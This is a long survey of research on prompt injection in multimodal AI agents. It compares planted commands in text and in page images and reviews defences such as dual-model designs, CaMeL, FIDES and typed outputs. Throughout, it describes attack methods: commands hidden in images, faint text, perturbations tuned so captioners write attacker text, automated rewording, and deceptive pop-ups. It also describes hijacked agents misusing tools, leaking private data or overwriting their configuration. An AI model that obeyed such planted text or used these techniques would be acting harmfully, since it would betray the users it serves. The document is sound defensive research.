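The Pictionary results suggest that transcribing images into text would strengthen a planted command, but they don't test this, because Pictionary turns text into images. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Beihang University, tested it as part of a larger comparison of text and page images.

They took 191 English documents with questions about them and planted a command in each. Every document existed in two versions, as text and as page images, with the same question, facts and wording of the command. The system prompt told the model that the document was untrusted and could not override the user. The planted commands asked for one of three operations:

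- **append**, which adds a marker, a string found nowhere else in the document, on a line after the answer
- **format**, which puts the marker and the answer together on one line in a set pattern
- **replace**, which gives a fixed phrase instead of the answer.

The table shows how often six models carried out each operation, first from text and then from images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
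|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0% | 72.12% → 0% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0% | 5.11% → 0% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0% |

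Liu and colleagues ran the transcript test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, using the append and format commands. They replaced the page images with a text recogniser's output and changed nothing else. On the 89 documents they could score in every condition, Qwen carried out the planted operation in 1.11% of cases when given page images, 41.80% when given transcripts of those pages and 70.96% when given the original text.

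An attacker evidently doesn't need a clean transcript. When the researchers corrected the recogniser's mistakes inside the planted command, obedience rose by only 3.33 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Those mistakes may therefore not explain why transcripts were weaker than the original. The correction mainly helped the model reproduce the marker exactly, which it did 14.44 points more often.

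### Reading a command and following it

Perhaps the models failed to read the commands in the images. If so, a sharper scan or a better model would remove the protection. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving three models separate tasks on the same pages. In one, the model had to copy out the planted passage without acting on it. In another, it had to identify the operation the passage asked for and the marker. They compared performance on both tasks with how often the models obeyed the passage when they were only answering the user's question.

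Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied 91% of the append commands in images and identified 91%, but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied 52%, identified 64% and obeyed none. Qwen copied 67% and obeyed none. A poor score on copying or identifying commands doesn't prove that a model missed them, because some models obeyed the passage instead of copying it. When the append commands were given as text, Qwen identified only 9% but obeyed 73%.

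The researchers also kept the pages fixed and changed what the user said about them. When the user gave permission to follow the document's instructions, without repeating them, Gemini carried out the planted append and format commands every time, in both images and text. Qwen also obeyed commands in images much more often, while GPT-5-nano's increase was smaller. The models could read and carry out many of the commands, but usually didn't without the user's permission.

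Legibility still matters, since larger type and higher resolution each raised the success of the replace command on Qwen by more than 25 points. Very coarse images made the model safer but worse at answering questions. Even at the default settings, Qwen scored 36.71 from images against 59.22 from text on questions that required it to combine two passages. Most of the other models lost little or nothing on those questions.

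### Where the model holds the command

Because Qwen is an open model, Liu and colleagues could also trace where the command is represented inside it. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of its input as it writes. In all 36 layers, the researchers stopped the rest of the input and the answer being written from attending to the tokens where the command appeared. They tested this on 48 documents and measured how often Qwen still produced the exact result the attacker wanted.

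| What they blocked | Text, append | Text, format | Image, append | Image, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.63% | 83.33% | 53.13% | 79.17% |
| The same number of other tokens | 93.75% | 86.46% | 48.96% | 80.21% |
| The command's own tokens | 0% | 0% | 46.88% | 76.04% |
| The whole page holding the command | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the command's own tokens stopped the attack completely with text but made almost no difference with images. The likely reason is that the image encoder mixes information across the page before passing it to the language model, so the visual tokens for the margins or the letterhead also carry the command. A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the command's own tokens blocked and replaced the rest of the page's visual tokens with those from a page whose command named a different marker. The model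 then produced that marker.

A developer therefore probably couldn't remove the invoice's grey line by deleting the visual tokens that cover it, and would have to erase it from the picture first. A transcript puts the command back in one place, where Qwen is more likely to obey it but a filter can also find and remove it. Being able to filter the command is a reasonable argument for converting images to text.

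### How far transcription strengthens an attack

The jump from 1.11% to 41.80% is the most direct evidence that transcription can strengthen an attack, but it comes from one small model and two mild operations, neither of which involved calling a tool. The size of the jump also depends heavily on how often the attack already succeeds from an image. Qwen replaced the user's answer in 77.96% of cases when the command was in an image and 98.73% when it was in text, so transcribing that command can't raise its success rate by much.

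Attackers can also make commands in images more effective. When Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page and worded it to refer to the user's question, Qwen followed commands in images far more often than in the main experiment. They then allowed the attacker up to eight different commands per document. By the eighth, the gap between text and images for append commands on Qwen had shrunk from 37 points to 3, and format commands succeeded every time in both forms. Results on Gemini were similar for those two operations, but replace commands remained less effective as images. On GPT-5-nano, images stayed safer for every operation, no matter how many commands the attacker tried.

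Some models rarely obey planted commands, even as text. Haiku 5.5 carried out no more than about 5% of them in any form, so transcription could raise that rate by at most a few percentage points. Transcription seems most dangerous for models like GPT-5-nano, which ignored nearly every command in an image but obeyed more than 70% of the append and format commands when they came as text. This is an inference from the model's results on the original text, because Liu and colleagues didn't give it transcripts.

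*Repeat-After-Me* reports contrary evidence from a test in which three commercial models received an attack image and an unfiltered transcript of it, with warnings before and after the transcript that it was untrusted. Attack success fell from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. So adding a clearly labelled transcript doesn't necessarily make attacks more likely to succeed. But, as in the test with cleaned text, the models still had the image and nobody had tuned the attacks to the defence. The Beihang transcripts also came with a warning in the system prompt and marks around the document, and Qwen still followed the instructions in two in five.

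All of this concerns verbatim transcripts. A free description might leave the command out, and neither study tested one.

### When the input is already an image

Zhang and colleagues say that Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a scanned PDF or a screenshot. It can weaken an attacker's text by turning it into an image, but it can't do this to an attack that arrives as one. At most, their results give developers a reason not to transcribe a scanned invoice, though leaving it as an image is hardly safe.

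*Repeat-After-Me* partly supports the modality gap. Ordinary commands written into images made three commercial models misuse a tool at most 18% of the time, and the paper suggests that models may treat words in an image as data. The much higher rates of 47% and 85% came after an automated attacker had used up to 1,600 queries on each image. When the planted line nearly matched the colour of the page, the attack success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but stayed at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A text recogniser that picked up such a faint line would pass it to the planner as fully legible text.

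Images can also make a text attack more effective. In a simulation of an OpenClaw agent in a public chat channel, text messages alone never got GPT-5.5 to overwrite its own configuration files, but a text message combined with a tuned image succeeded 90% of the time. This suggests that keeping strangers' text out of the planner does little good if their images still reach it directly.

Some attacks work without getting the model to follow instructions from an untrusted source. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents with pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a message that a session had expired. The button led to a page or file the attacker controlled, and the address wasn't visible on the screen. After up to ten rounds of revision against each defence, the attacks succeeded on average 91.87%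 of the time against agents that saw only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time against agents that also received a text list of the page's buttons and fields. A reluctance to follow instructions in images won't stop an agent from clicking "sign in" when its task seems to require it.

### Refusing and obeying

The jailbreak evidence says that text makes models safer, and the prompt injection evidence says that text makes them easier to command. Both can be true, because an attack has to get past two separate behaviours. Roughly,

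$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{the model takes up the instruction}) \times P(\text{it does not refuse})$$

where the second probability applies once the model has taken up the instruction. In a jailbreak the user wants the instruction followed, and models follow a lone instruction almost every time in either form. The first probability is close to one, so the outcome depends on refusal. In a prompt injection the stranger's instruction competes with the user's and usually asks for something ordinary, so the outcome depends on whether the model takes it up at all.

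Refusal seems to depend mainly on words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that unsafe training examples with pictures are hard to collect, so multimodal models mostly inherit their refusals from the language model they are built on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, pairing harmful images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Every model refused more often when the activity was written out in the image (62% to 100% of the time) than when it was pictured (10% to 93%).

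Li and colleagues also searched the models for neurons (single units of the network) that drive refusal. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, and disabling them cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. For harmful images, they found zero to nine per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect. This is consistent with the gains from ECSO's captions on harmful pictures.

The evidence from jailbreaks doesn't favour text on every model, however. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to four models as text and as images. The prompts worked much better as text on GPT-4o (36% against 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% against 22%), somewhat better on Mistral Large 3 (85% against 76%) and about equally well on Qwen3-VL-4B. Some prompts contained character strings that an optimiser had generated to work as text, and these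 lost most of their effect on GPT-4o and Claude when shown as images. But ordinary written jailbreaks also worked less often as images, falling from 10% to 2% on GPT-4o and from 43% to 21% on Claude.

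## The case for passing only fixed-format answers

The attacker's words still reach the planner whether developers turn a picture into text or text into a picture. Supporters of a stricter design therefore argue that free text is never a security boundary, whatever it was converted from, and that the planner should receive only values that cannot express an instruction.

A free description can let an attacker write to the planner, even though the converter chooses the words. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model reads untrusted bug reports and sends short written hints to a second model, which makes the repairs. When a bug report told the first model to copy a particular message into its hint, the model did so every time.

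### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads anything a stranger may have written. It has no tools, and it could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. An ordinary software controller passes data between the models and runs the tools.

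The planner handles untrusted content through opaque variables, which are names for content it cannot see. The bill-paying agent would work like this:

1. The planner asks for the latest invoice. The controller fetches it, stores it as `VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the total in `VAR1`. The controller supplies the page and stores the reply as `VAR2`.
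3. The planner orders a payment of `VAR2`, and the controller fills in the actual amount when it runs the payment tool.

The grey line may take over the quarantined model, but the planner reads only the two names. Willison lets the planner see the quarantined model's output in one case, when that model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. Ordinary software can then check that the output is one of those categories before showing it to the planner.

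Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also sees some of the quarantined model's output, which an attacker could use to persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website.

### CaMeL and the changed address

The planner can also do harm without reading any of an attacker's instructions, if it acts on a false value. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model look up the address. An attacker who can write in the notes makes that model return the attacker's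 address instead, and the planner sends the document there.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, it might be:

```
page = read_attachment("invoice.pdf")
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", page, format=Amount)
pay(supplier="Acme Paper", amount=amount)
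```

A special interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Here `amount` inherits the tags of `page` because the quarantined model derived it from the page. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Bob's case, the policy could allow the document to be sent to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's confirmation for any other.

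The planner doesn't inspect untrusted values, since it writes the program before the agent has read them. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

Strict policies block a lot of useful work too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without attacks, the models completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with the policies off, but only 18 each with them on. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, and only five of 622 did with them off, so separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted data had already stopped nearly all of them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool or file that the planner's program would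 never use.

### FIDES and values the planner may read

Some agents choose each step as they go and must learn something from what they read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner learn from what it reads, under restrictions.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. The planner's conversation also has a label, and when a tool returns a result, FIDES puts a field in a variable only if the field's label is stricter than the conversation's. The planner might therefore see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

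Two extra tools let the planner work with hidden content. The first, `query_llm`, sends a variable to a quarantined model with a question and a required output format, and stores the answer in a new variable. The second, `inspect`, shows the planner a variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. If that label is untrusted, a policy can block payments and other consequential actions.

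The labels can also include a value's type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a fixed list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

Because a yes or no carries so little, a policy may let the planner act on one that came from a stranger's email. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and schedule the meeting if there is one:

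1. The agent fetches the emails and keeps their contents in a variable.
2. The planner uses `query_llm` to ask whether they contain a meeting request, with yes or no as the only possible answers.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner uses `query_llm` again to put the meeting details in another variable.
5. The planner creates the calendar event from that variable without reading it.

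The attacker can make the agent create a false meeting, but cannot make it forward the user's files.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attacks on FIDES when it enforced its policies, compared with 152 on an undefended agent. When there were no attacks, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the simulated workplace, while the undefended agent completed 70% to 99%. These tests provide little evidence about short answers, because the researchers left out the enforced output formats, which most tasks did not need.

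### Type-directed privilege separation

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) developed and tested an idea that FIDES only sketches. They let four types of value pass from the quarantined model to the planner: integers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. They argue that numbers and yes/no values cannot carry a command, because a command needs some free text, and that a developer can check every item on a list beforehand. Text that the planner doesn't need to read can still travel in opaque variables.

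The planner can receive several values at once, but a long enough list of numbers can spell out a message. Computers store each character as a number, so 60 integers can encode a 60-character command. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit lists to a small maximum length.

Structured output, a feature that most model providers offer, enforces the format. A model writes one token at a time, and structured output rules out any token that would break the format. Even a hijacked model can then answer a yes/no question only with yes or no. The quarantined model could read the invoice as a picture, a transcript or both, because the restriction applies to its output.

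### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to base decisions on untrusted text, each in an undefended version and a version with typed answers.

The shopping agent searches a simulated store whose customer reviews may contain injections. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using the median limits how far one hostile review can shift the result.

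The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. A description of the meeting goes into an opaque variable. A separate model, which never sees the incoming messages, writes the replies.

The bug-fixing agent needs more information. From a bug report, the quarantined model picks one of about 50 bug types, estimates the size of the fix and lists suspicious code by file number and line numbers. Another model, which is not given the report, writes three repair plans from this information. A quarantined judge compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one. The planner then has a plan in ordinary prose, although the judge has passed on less than two bits.

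| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended → typed | Attack success, undefended → typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The security claim rests mainly on the design, because the attacker's words never reach the planner. The results are better evidence of how much performance the design loses. The loss was negligible for the first two agents, but the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to bug reports, where the written explanation often matters.

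### The invoice in 29 bits

If an answer has $k$ fields and field $i$ has $n_i$ allowed values, the whole answer can carry at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 n_i$$

bits. The invoice needs three fields.

| Field | Allowed values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Whole numbers up to 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| Currency | 8 currencies | 3 |
| Supplier | 64 known suppliers | 6 |
| Total | 512 million combinations | about 29 |

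Allowing cents would add about seven bits, but the answer would still carry far fewer bits than a 60-character command (about 400). More importantly, none of the answer's fields can hold words chosen by the attacker.

The answer has no field for a bank account. Ordinary software takes the supplier from the answer and looks up the account in the firm's own records, so the grey line can't change it. The line can still make the quarantined model report the wrong amount or supplier.

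### When a number can act as a command

Jacob and colleagues' definition of an integer sets no upper limit, and a large enough number can encode any text. A 60-character command fits into a number of about 120 digits. The invoice format avoids this by capping the amount at one million, and other integer fields need a limit too.

Small values also add up. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on a program with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each. A file number takes 12 bits, the first and last line numbers take 10 each, and the region's role, one of eight, takes 3. Each region then carries 35 bits, so a list of 12 regions can hold more information than a 60-character command. Answers to repeated questions add up in the same way, so a developer has to count the bits across a whole task. For an attack to work, the planner would also have to decode the numbers as text and obey the result. That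 seems unlikely, but it depends on the planner's behaviour, which a security boundary is meant to avoid relying on.

A more practical danger is that the agent's own program treats a value as a command. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL with its policies off, on a task where the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents decided which branch ran. The attacker could therefore choose the tool even though the planner never read the file.

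Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model choose from a list of tasks such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This can be safe, provided the user would let a stranger trigger any task on the list. Forwarding an email probably doesn't meet that condition unless a policy also controls where the email goes.

### Names, addresses and quotations

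Many tasks need text that can't be listed in advance. If the supplier wants a reference quoted with the payment, the quarantined model can put it in an opaque variable for the payment tool to use. This works because the planner can arrange the payment without reading the reference.

An address is riskier because it determines where something goes, as Bob's did. Checking that it looks like an email address doesn't help much, since the attacker's address looks like one too. The part before the @ sign can be up to 64 characters long, so an address might even contain a short instruction that would reach the planner if the planner could read it. The agent needs to compare the address with trusted records or ask the user. Similarly, an invoice from anyone other than the 64 suppliers has to go to a clerk.

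A quotation is meant for a person to read, so putting it in an opaque variable only passes the attacker's words to the user. Garby and colleagues mention a case in which AgentDojo counted an attack on CaMeL as successful because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. The user received the attacker's text, but the attack did not hijack the agent.

When the planner itself has to understand an explanation, as in many bug reports, an opaque variable is no help.

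### Who writes the format

In Jacob and colleagues' design, the developer writes the format. The researchers needed considerable testing on a separate set of bug reports to settle on the bug-fixing format, and they list this work as a limitation. In FIDES, the planner can write a format for each question as it goes. This is more flexible, and an attacker has little influence over the format as long as the planner has read nothing untrusted. If the planner asks for free text, the label records that, and a policy can stop the planner from acting on the text.

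The entries on a list also need checking. If suppliers can edit their own names in the firm's records, one could put an instruction there, and the planner would read it when that supplier was chosen. Giving the planner only a supplier number would be safer. The bug-fixing agent converts each file number back into a file name, so someone who can add files to the project could also choose words that the planner reads.

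Hu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the typed design, now argue that fixed formats take too much engineering for each task. In *Twin Agent*, the planner instead receives hints of up to 100 characters in ordinary language, after a detector has checked them for injections. With GPT-5.2, the system fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs. An undefended agent fixed 61.2%, and a planner that received no information from the bug reports fixed none. The typed design scored 23 points lower than an undefended agent, though it was tested on a different selection from the same benchmark.

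Fixed attacks never succeeded against the hint system on these bugs, but 3.3% succeeded on a set of customer-record and finance tasks. Hu and colleagues then tuned malicious hints against the bug-fixing planner and put instructions in the bug reports for the first model to pass them on. The detector missed at least one such hint in 57 of the 232 cases, and the planner carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). None of the 11 succeeded again in five reruns each, but an attacker may need only one success. A 100-character hint can carry about 660 bits, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer no formal guarantee, so the hints are a probabilistic defence.

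### What proofs say about the dual-model pattern

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs, to work out what several agent designs guarantee. The analysis compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks on its tool calls but never obeys untrusted content. Some disclosure may be part of the job, as when an assistant tells people when its user is free. The agent is secure if, for any two possible values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the user's private data,

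$$\text{the agent reveals which of } s_1, s_2 \text{ is true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reference agent can too}$$

In the plain dual-model pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer. Dongol proved that a corrupted answer is enough to leak private data. If the quarantined model has access to the user's notes, an injection can make it copy them into an answer that the plan then sends to the attacker. This result suggests that answers that leave the system are an important exception to Jacob and colleagues' position that the quarantined model can read content from any source without special restrictions because it cannot choose actions. The converter for the invoice should have access to the invoice and no other private data.

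Adding CaMeL-style tags stops this leak whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker cannot see refused requests. In Dongol's example, however, the tags also block the honest reply, so the agent sends nothing.

Even a one-bit answer can leak information. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants and pass the tag check, but a hijacked model can reveal something about the user's notes by choosing which one is sent. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, but Dongol leaves it for future work.

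Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in CaMeL's code. If a program skips a step because of a secret, the variable that step would have changed keeps its public tag, even though its value now reveals the secret. They also found that an attacker could exploit CaMeL's retry loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Their own system, which has machine-checked security proofs, also tracks data through the retry loop.

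Dongol also proved that if nothing that reaches the model can act as an instruction, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, whatever its plan. This favours fixed formats, because Dongol names a typed interface as one way to meet the condition. But the analysis covers only leaks, not attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as one that makes it send €12,400 to a supplier who is owed €1,240.

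### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about how reliably attackers can control the converter's output. If they can rarely determine what a captioner or speech recogniser writes, a filtered description may be safe enough for many jobs, and designing fixed formats would be hard to justify. If they can do so reliably, converting everything to text lets them send their own text to the planner, and developers would have to restrict the output or avoid converting the content to text.

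The information the planner loses matters just as much. Review scores were enough to choose a product, but fixing a bug often took more than code locations. Transcripts and descriptions also omit details the planner may need, such as that a line on the invoice was faint or that a voice on a recording was not the user's.

Even an answer in a fixed format may still mislead the agent. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The agent was following the user's instructions, and the payment details were in the right format. The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and treats it as outside the threats the system covers.

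## Whether an attacker can control what is written about an image

An accurate text recogniser copies the grey line from the invoice into its transcript because the line is on the page. Copying text is its job, so a better recogniser copies more of the attacker's words, and another part of the agent has to deal with them. An attacker can also alter an image's pixels to make a captioner write a sentence that appears nowhere in the picture. This is a malfunction, which a more robust converter or a check against a second converter might prevent.

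### Two hundred attacks on a web agent

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured how often an attacker could control an image captioner and what the agent then did. They wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena, a set of working test websites with classified adverts, a shop and a forum. In each task, the attacker's goal differs from the user's. The attacker tries either to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a price or colour, or to make it take an action, such as adding an item to the basket or posting a comment.

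The attacker was an ordinary seller or forum member who could change only their own listing or post. Depending on the test, they could either add a piece of text or make changes too small for people to notice in a single picture covering less than 5% of the page. A script then checked the website or the agent's answer to see whether the attack had succeeded.

Wu and colleagues picked tasks that an agent could complete without interference and started each run on the page with the attacker's content. An agent browsing freely might never reach that page, so its overall risk would be lower than the attack success rates.

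### How influence passes between components

The study treats an agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that uses its output. For any output $c$, the adversarial influence $\text{AdvIn}(c)$ is 1 if a component that followed $c$ perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 if it would not. The weight of an edge $e$ is the average influence of the outputs that pass along it:

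$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\text{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Here $p_e$ is the distribution of outputs on that edge during an attack.

Suppose an attacker gets a false account number into 80% of the captions a converter writes about invoices, and the planner acts on half of those captions. The edge from the converter to the planner then has a weight of 0.8, and the edge from the planner to its tools 0.4. The 0.8 doesn't depend on the planner, so a developer can reuse it with a different planner. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures the planner's resistance to the attack.

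If the payment tool then rejects every account that isn't in the firm's records, the weight after that check is zero. In these terms, a security boundary is a component that keeps its outgoing weight at zero whatever it receives. Measuring the weight can't prove that a component is a security boundary, because the measurement reflects only the attacks that somebody tried.

### Captions that carried the attacker's text

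Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the planner in three arrangements, each with an altered picture on the page.

| What the planner received | How the attacker tuned the picture | Captions with the attacker's message | Tasks hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from an open captioner | Directly on that captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Screenshot and captions GPT-4o had written | On four public image encoders | 38% | 19% |
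| Screenshot only | On four public image encoders | none written | 10% |

Anyone can download the open captioner, so the researchers could compute which pixel changes would make it write a chosen text. Some of their target texts were commands several sentences long, unlike a normal caption. In eleven of the twelve examples they print, the captioner wrote the target text word for word.

GPT-4o acted on about a third of the hostile captions. Attackers hijacked an older planner, GPT-4V, in 67% of tasks. When attackers could type text directly into a listing, they hijacked GPT-4o 40% of the time, so with the captioner, an attacker who controlled only a picture had almost as much power as one who controlled text.

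The drop from 31% with a captioner to 10% without one may overstate the risk that a captioner adds, because the two figures come from different attacks. The researchers had full access to the captioner but none to GPT-4o's internals, so for the agent without captions they had to tune the picture on other models and hope that the effect carried over. With access to those internals, they might have hijacked that agent far more often. Part of the gap still reflects a real risk of using an open captioner, because attackers can download it too.

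Comparing 19% with 10% is fairer because the attack and model are the same and only the captions differ. One likely reason is that a captioner processes each picture separately, while the planner receives the attacker's picture as a small part of a screenshot. In a simplified test, the transferred attack worked 13% of the time when the picture was small and accompanied by an accurate description of the original, and 55% of the time when the picture was larger and had no such description.

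All three agents kept the screenshot, so GPT-4o could notice when a caption contradicted it. The planner in a text-first design receives only text and can't make this comparison. For that design, the 92% is more worrying than the 31%, because it is the share of captions that would hijack a planner that believed everything it read.

### Rephrasing captions and checking them

Wu and colleagues tried two warning prompts against the attack on the open captioner, and neither reduced its success rate. The first told the planner to trust pictures over their descriptions and to ignore planted instructions. The second told it to stop if a description contradicted its picture or if it found planted instructions. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

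A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the original if the two disagreed. This cut the success rate of the captioner attack to nearly zero, but it required many extra calls to the model, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

However, the check uses GPT-4o's caption whenever the captions conflict, so an attacker who knows about the check only has to fool GPT-4o. The transferred attack had already succeeded on 38% of GPT-4o's captions, a figure Wu and colleagues give as the ceiling for a determined attacker. They did not run the combined attack, and a stronger attack on GPT-4o would raise that ceiling.

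### Results on newer models

Perturbations that transfer from one model to another have become less reliable, at least for precise goals. *Repeat-After-Me* retested Wu and colleagues' transferred attack on six newer models, and it never succeeded, even with no limit on how much the image could change. But an attack counted as a success only if the model made an exact tool call or disclosed a particular private fact. A false caption is an easier goal, because its wording can vary and still mislead the planner.

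Results from another transferred attack support the same conclusion. According to a benchmark aggregator, the attack by Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) controlled captions 79% of the time on Gemini 2.5, 56% on GPT-5 and 8% on Claude 4.5, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. *Repeat-After-Me* tried the same method on its six models and got the required tool call at most 10% of the time. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but text-first designs give attackers the easier goal, because they only have to control a caption and the planner makes the tool call.

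Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, altered pictures so that a model would answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. They tuned each picture on one open model and tried it on others. On four older models, the attack worked between 52% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the set of pictures. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, it worked 13% to 29% of the time, even though they had tuned the pictures on its predecessor. An earlier method, which left more visible traces, worked 56% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL with one set of pictures, so newer models do not resist all such attacks equally well.

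An attacker may do better with faint writing than with transferred perturbations. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) compared the two on LLaVA-Next-72B, using 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to choose the breed from four options and was right 91% of the time without an attack. Under the strictest limit on pixel changes, faint writing made it name the attacker's chosen breed in 37.6% of cases, compared with at most 7.8% for transferred perturbations. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 76.6% and 12.6%. Faint writing also took far less computation.

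### What Repeat-After-Me tested

The attacks in *Repeat-After-Me* also use written words, but an automated attacker keeps revising them. The attacker controls one picture and cannot influence the user's request, the system prompt, the tools or the earlier conversation. It can send pictures to the model and read the replies, but cannot inspect the model's internals. The user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document, so the planted words have to compete with a real task.

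Earlier attacks mostly described what the attacker wanted done. This attack asks the model to begin its reply with a supplied opening, so the model can also answer the user's question and has less reason to see a conflict. Revising the wording matters most against well-defended models. On Claude Opus 4.7, 4% of attacks with the basic wording produced the required tool call, compared with 47% with the full search. Other attacks sought private facts that the system prompt told the model not to reveal. They succeeded 90% of the time on Opus 4.7 and 99% on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

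An attacker doesn't need to know the user's exact document. When the researchers reused successful wording with a different picture and question, it still produced the tool call 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 66% on Gemini.

The researchers also tried several simple defences against the tool-call attack.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
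| Warning that words in images are data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Compressing the picture | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Adding a filtered transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding an unfiltered transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

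The warnings probably explain much of why the unfiltered transcript did better than the filtered one on its own. Telling the model that words in images are data, with no transcript, worked better on every model than a filtered transcript without a warning. The unfiltered transcript also seems to help, since it beat both plain warnings on all three models. Seeing the planted words labelled as untrusted text may help a model, but the study did not test this.

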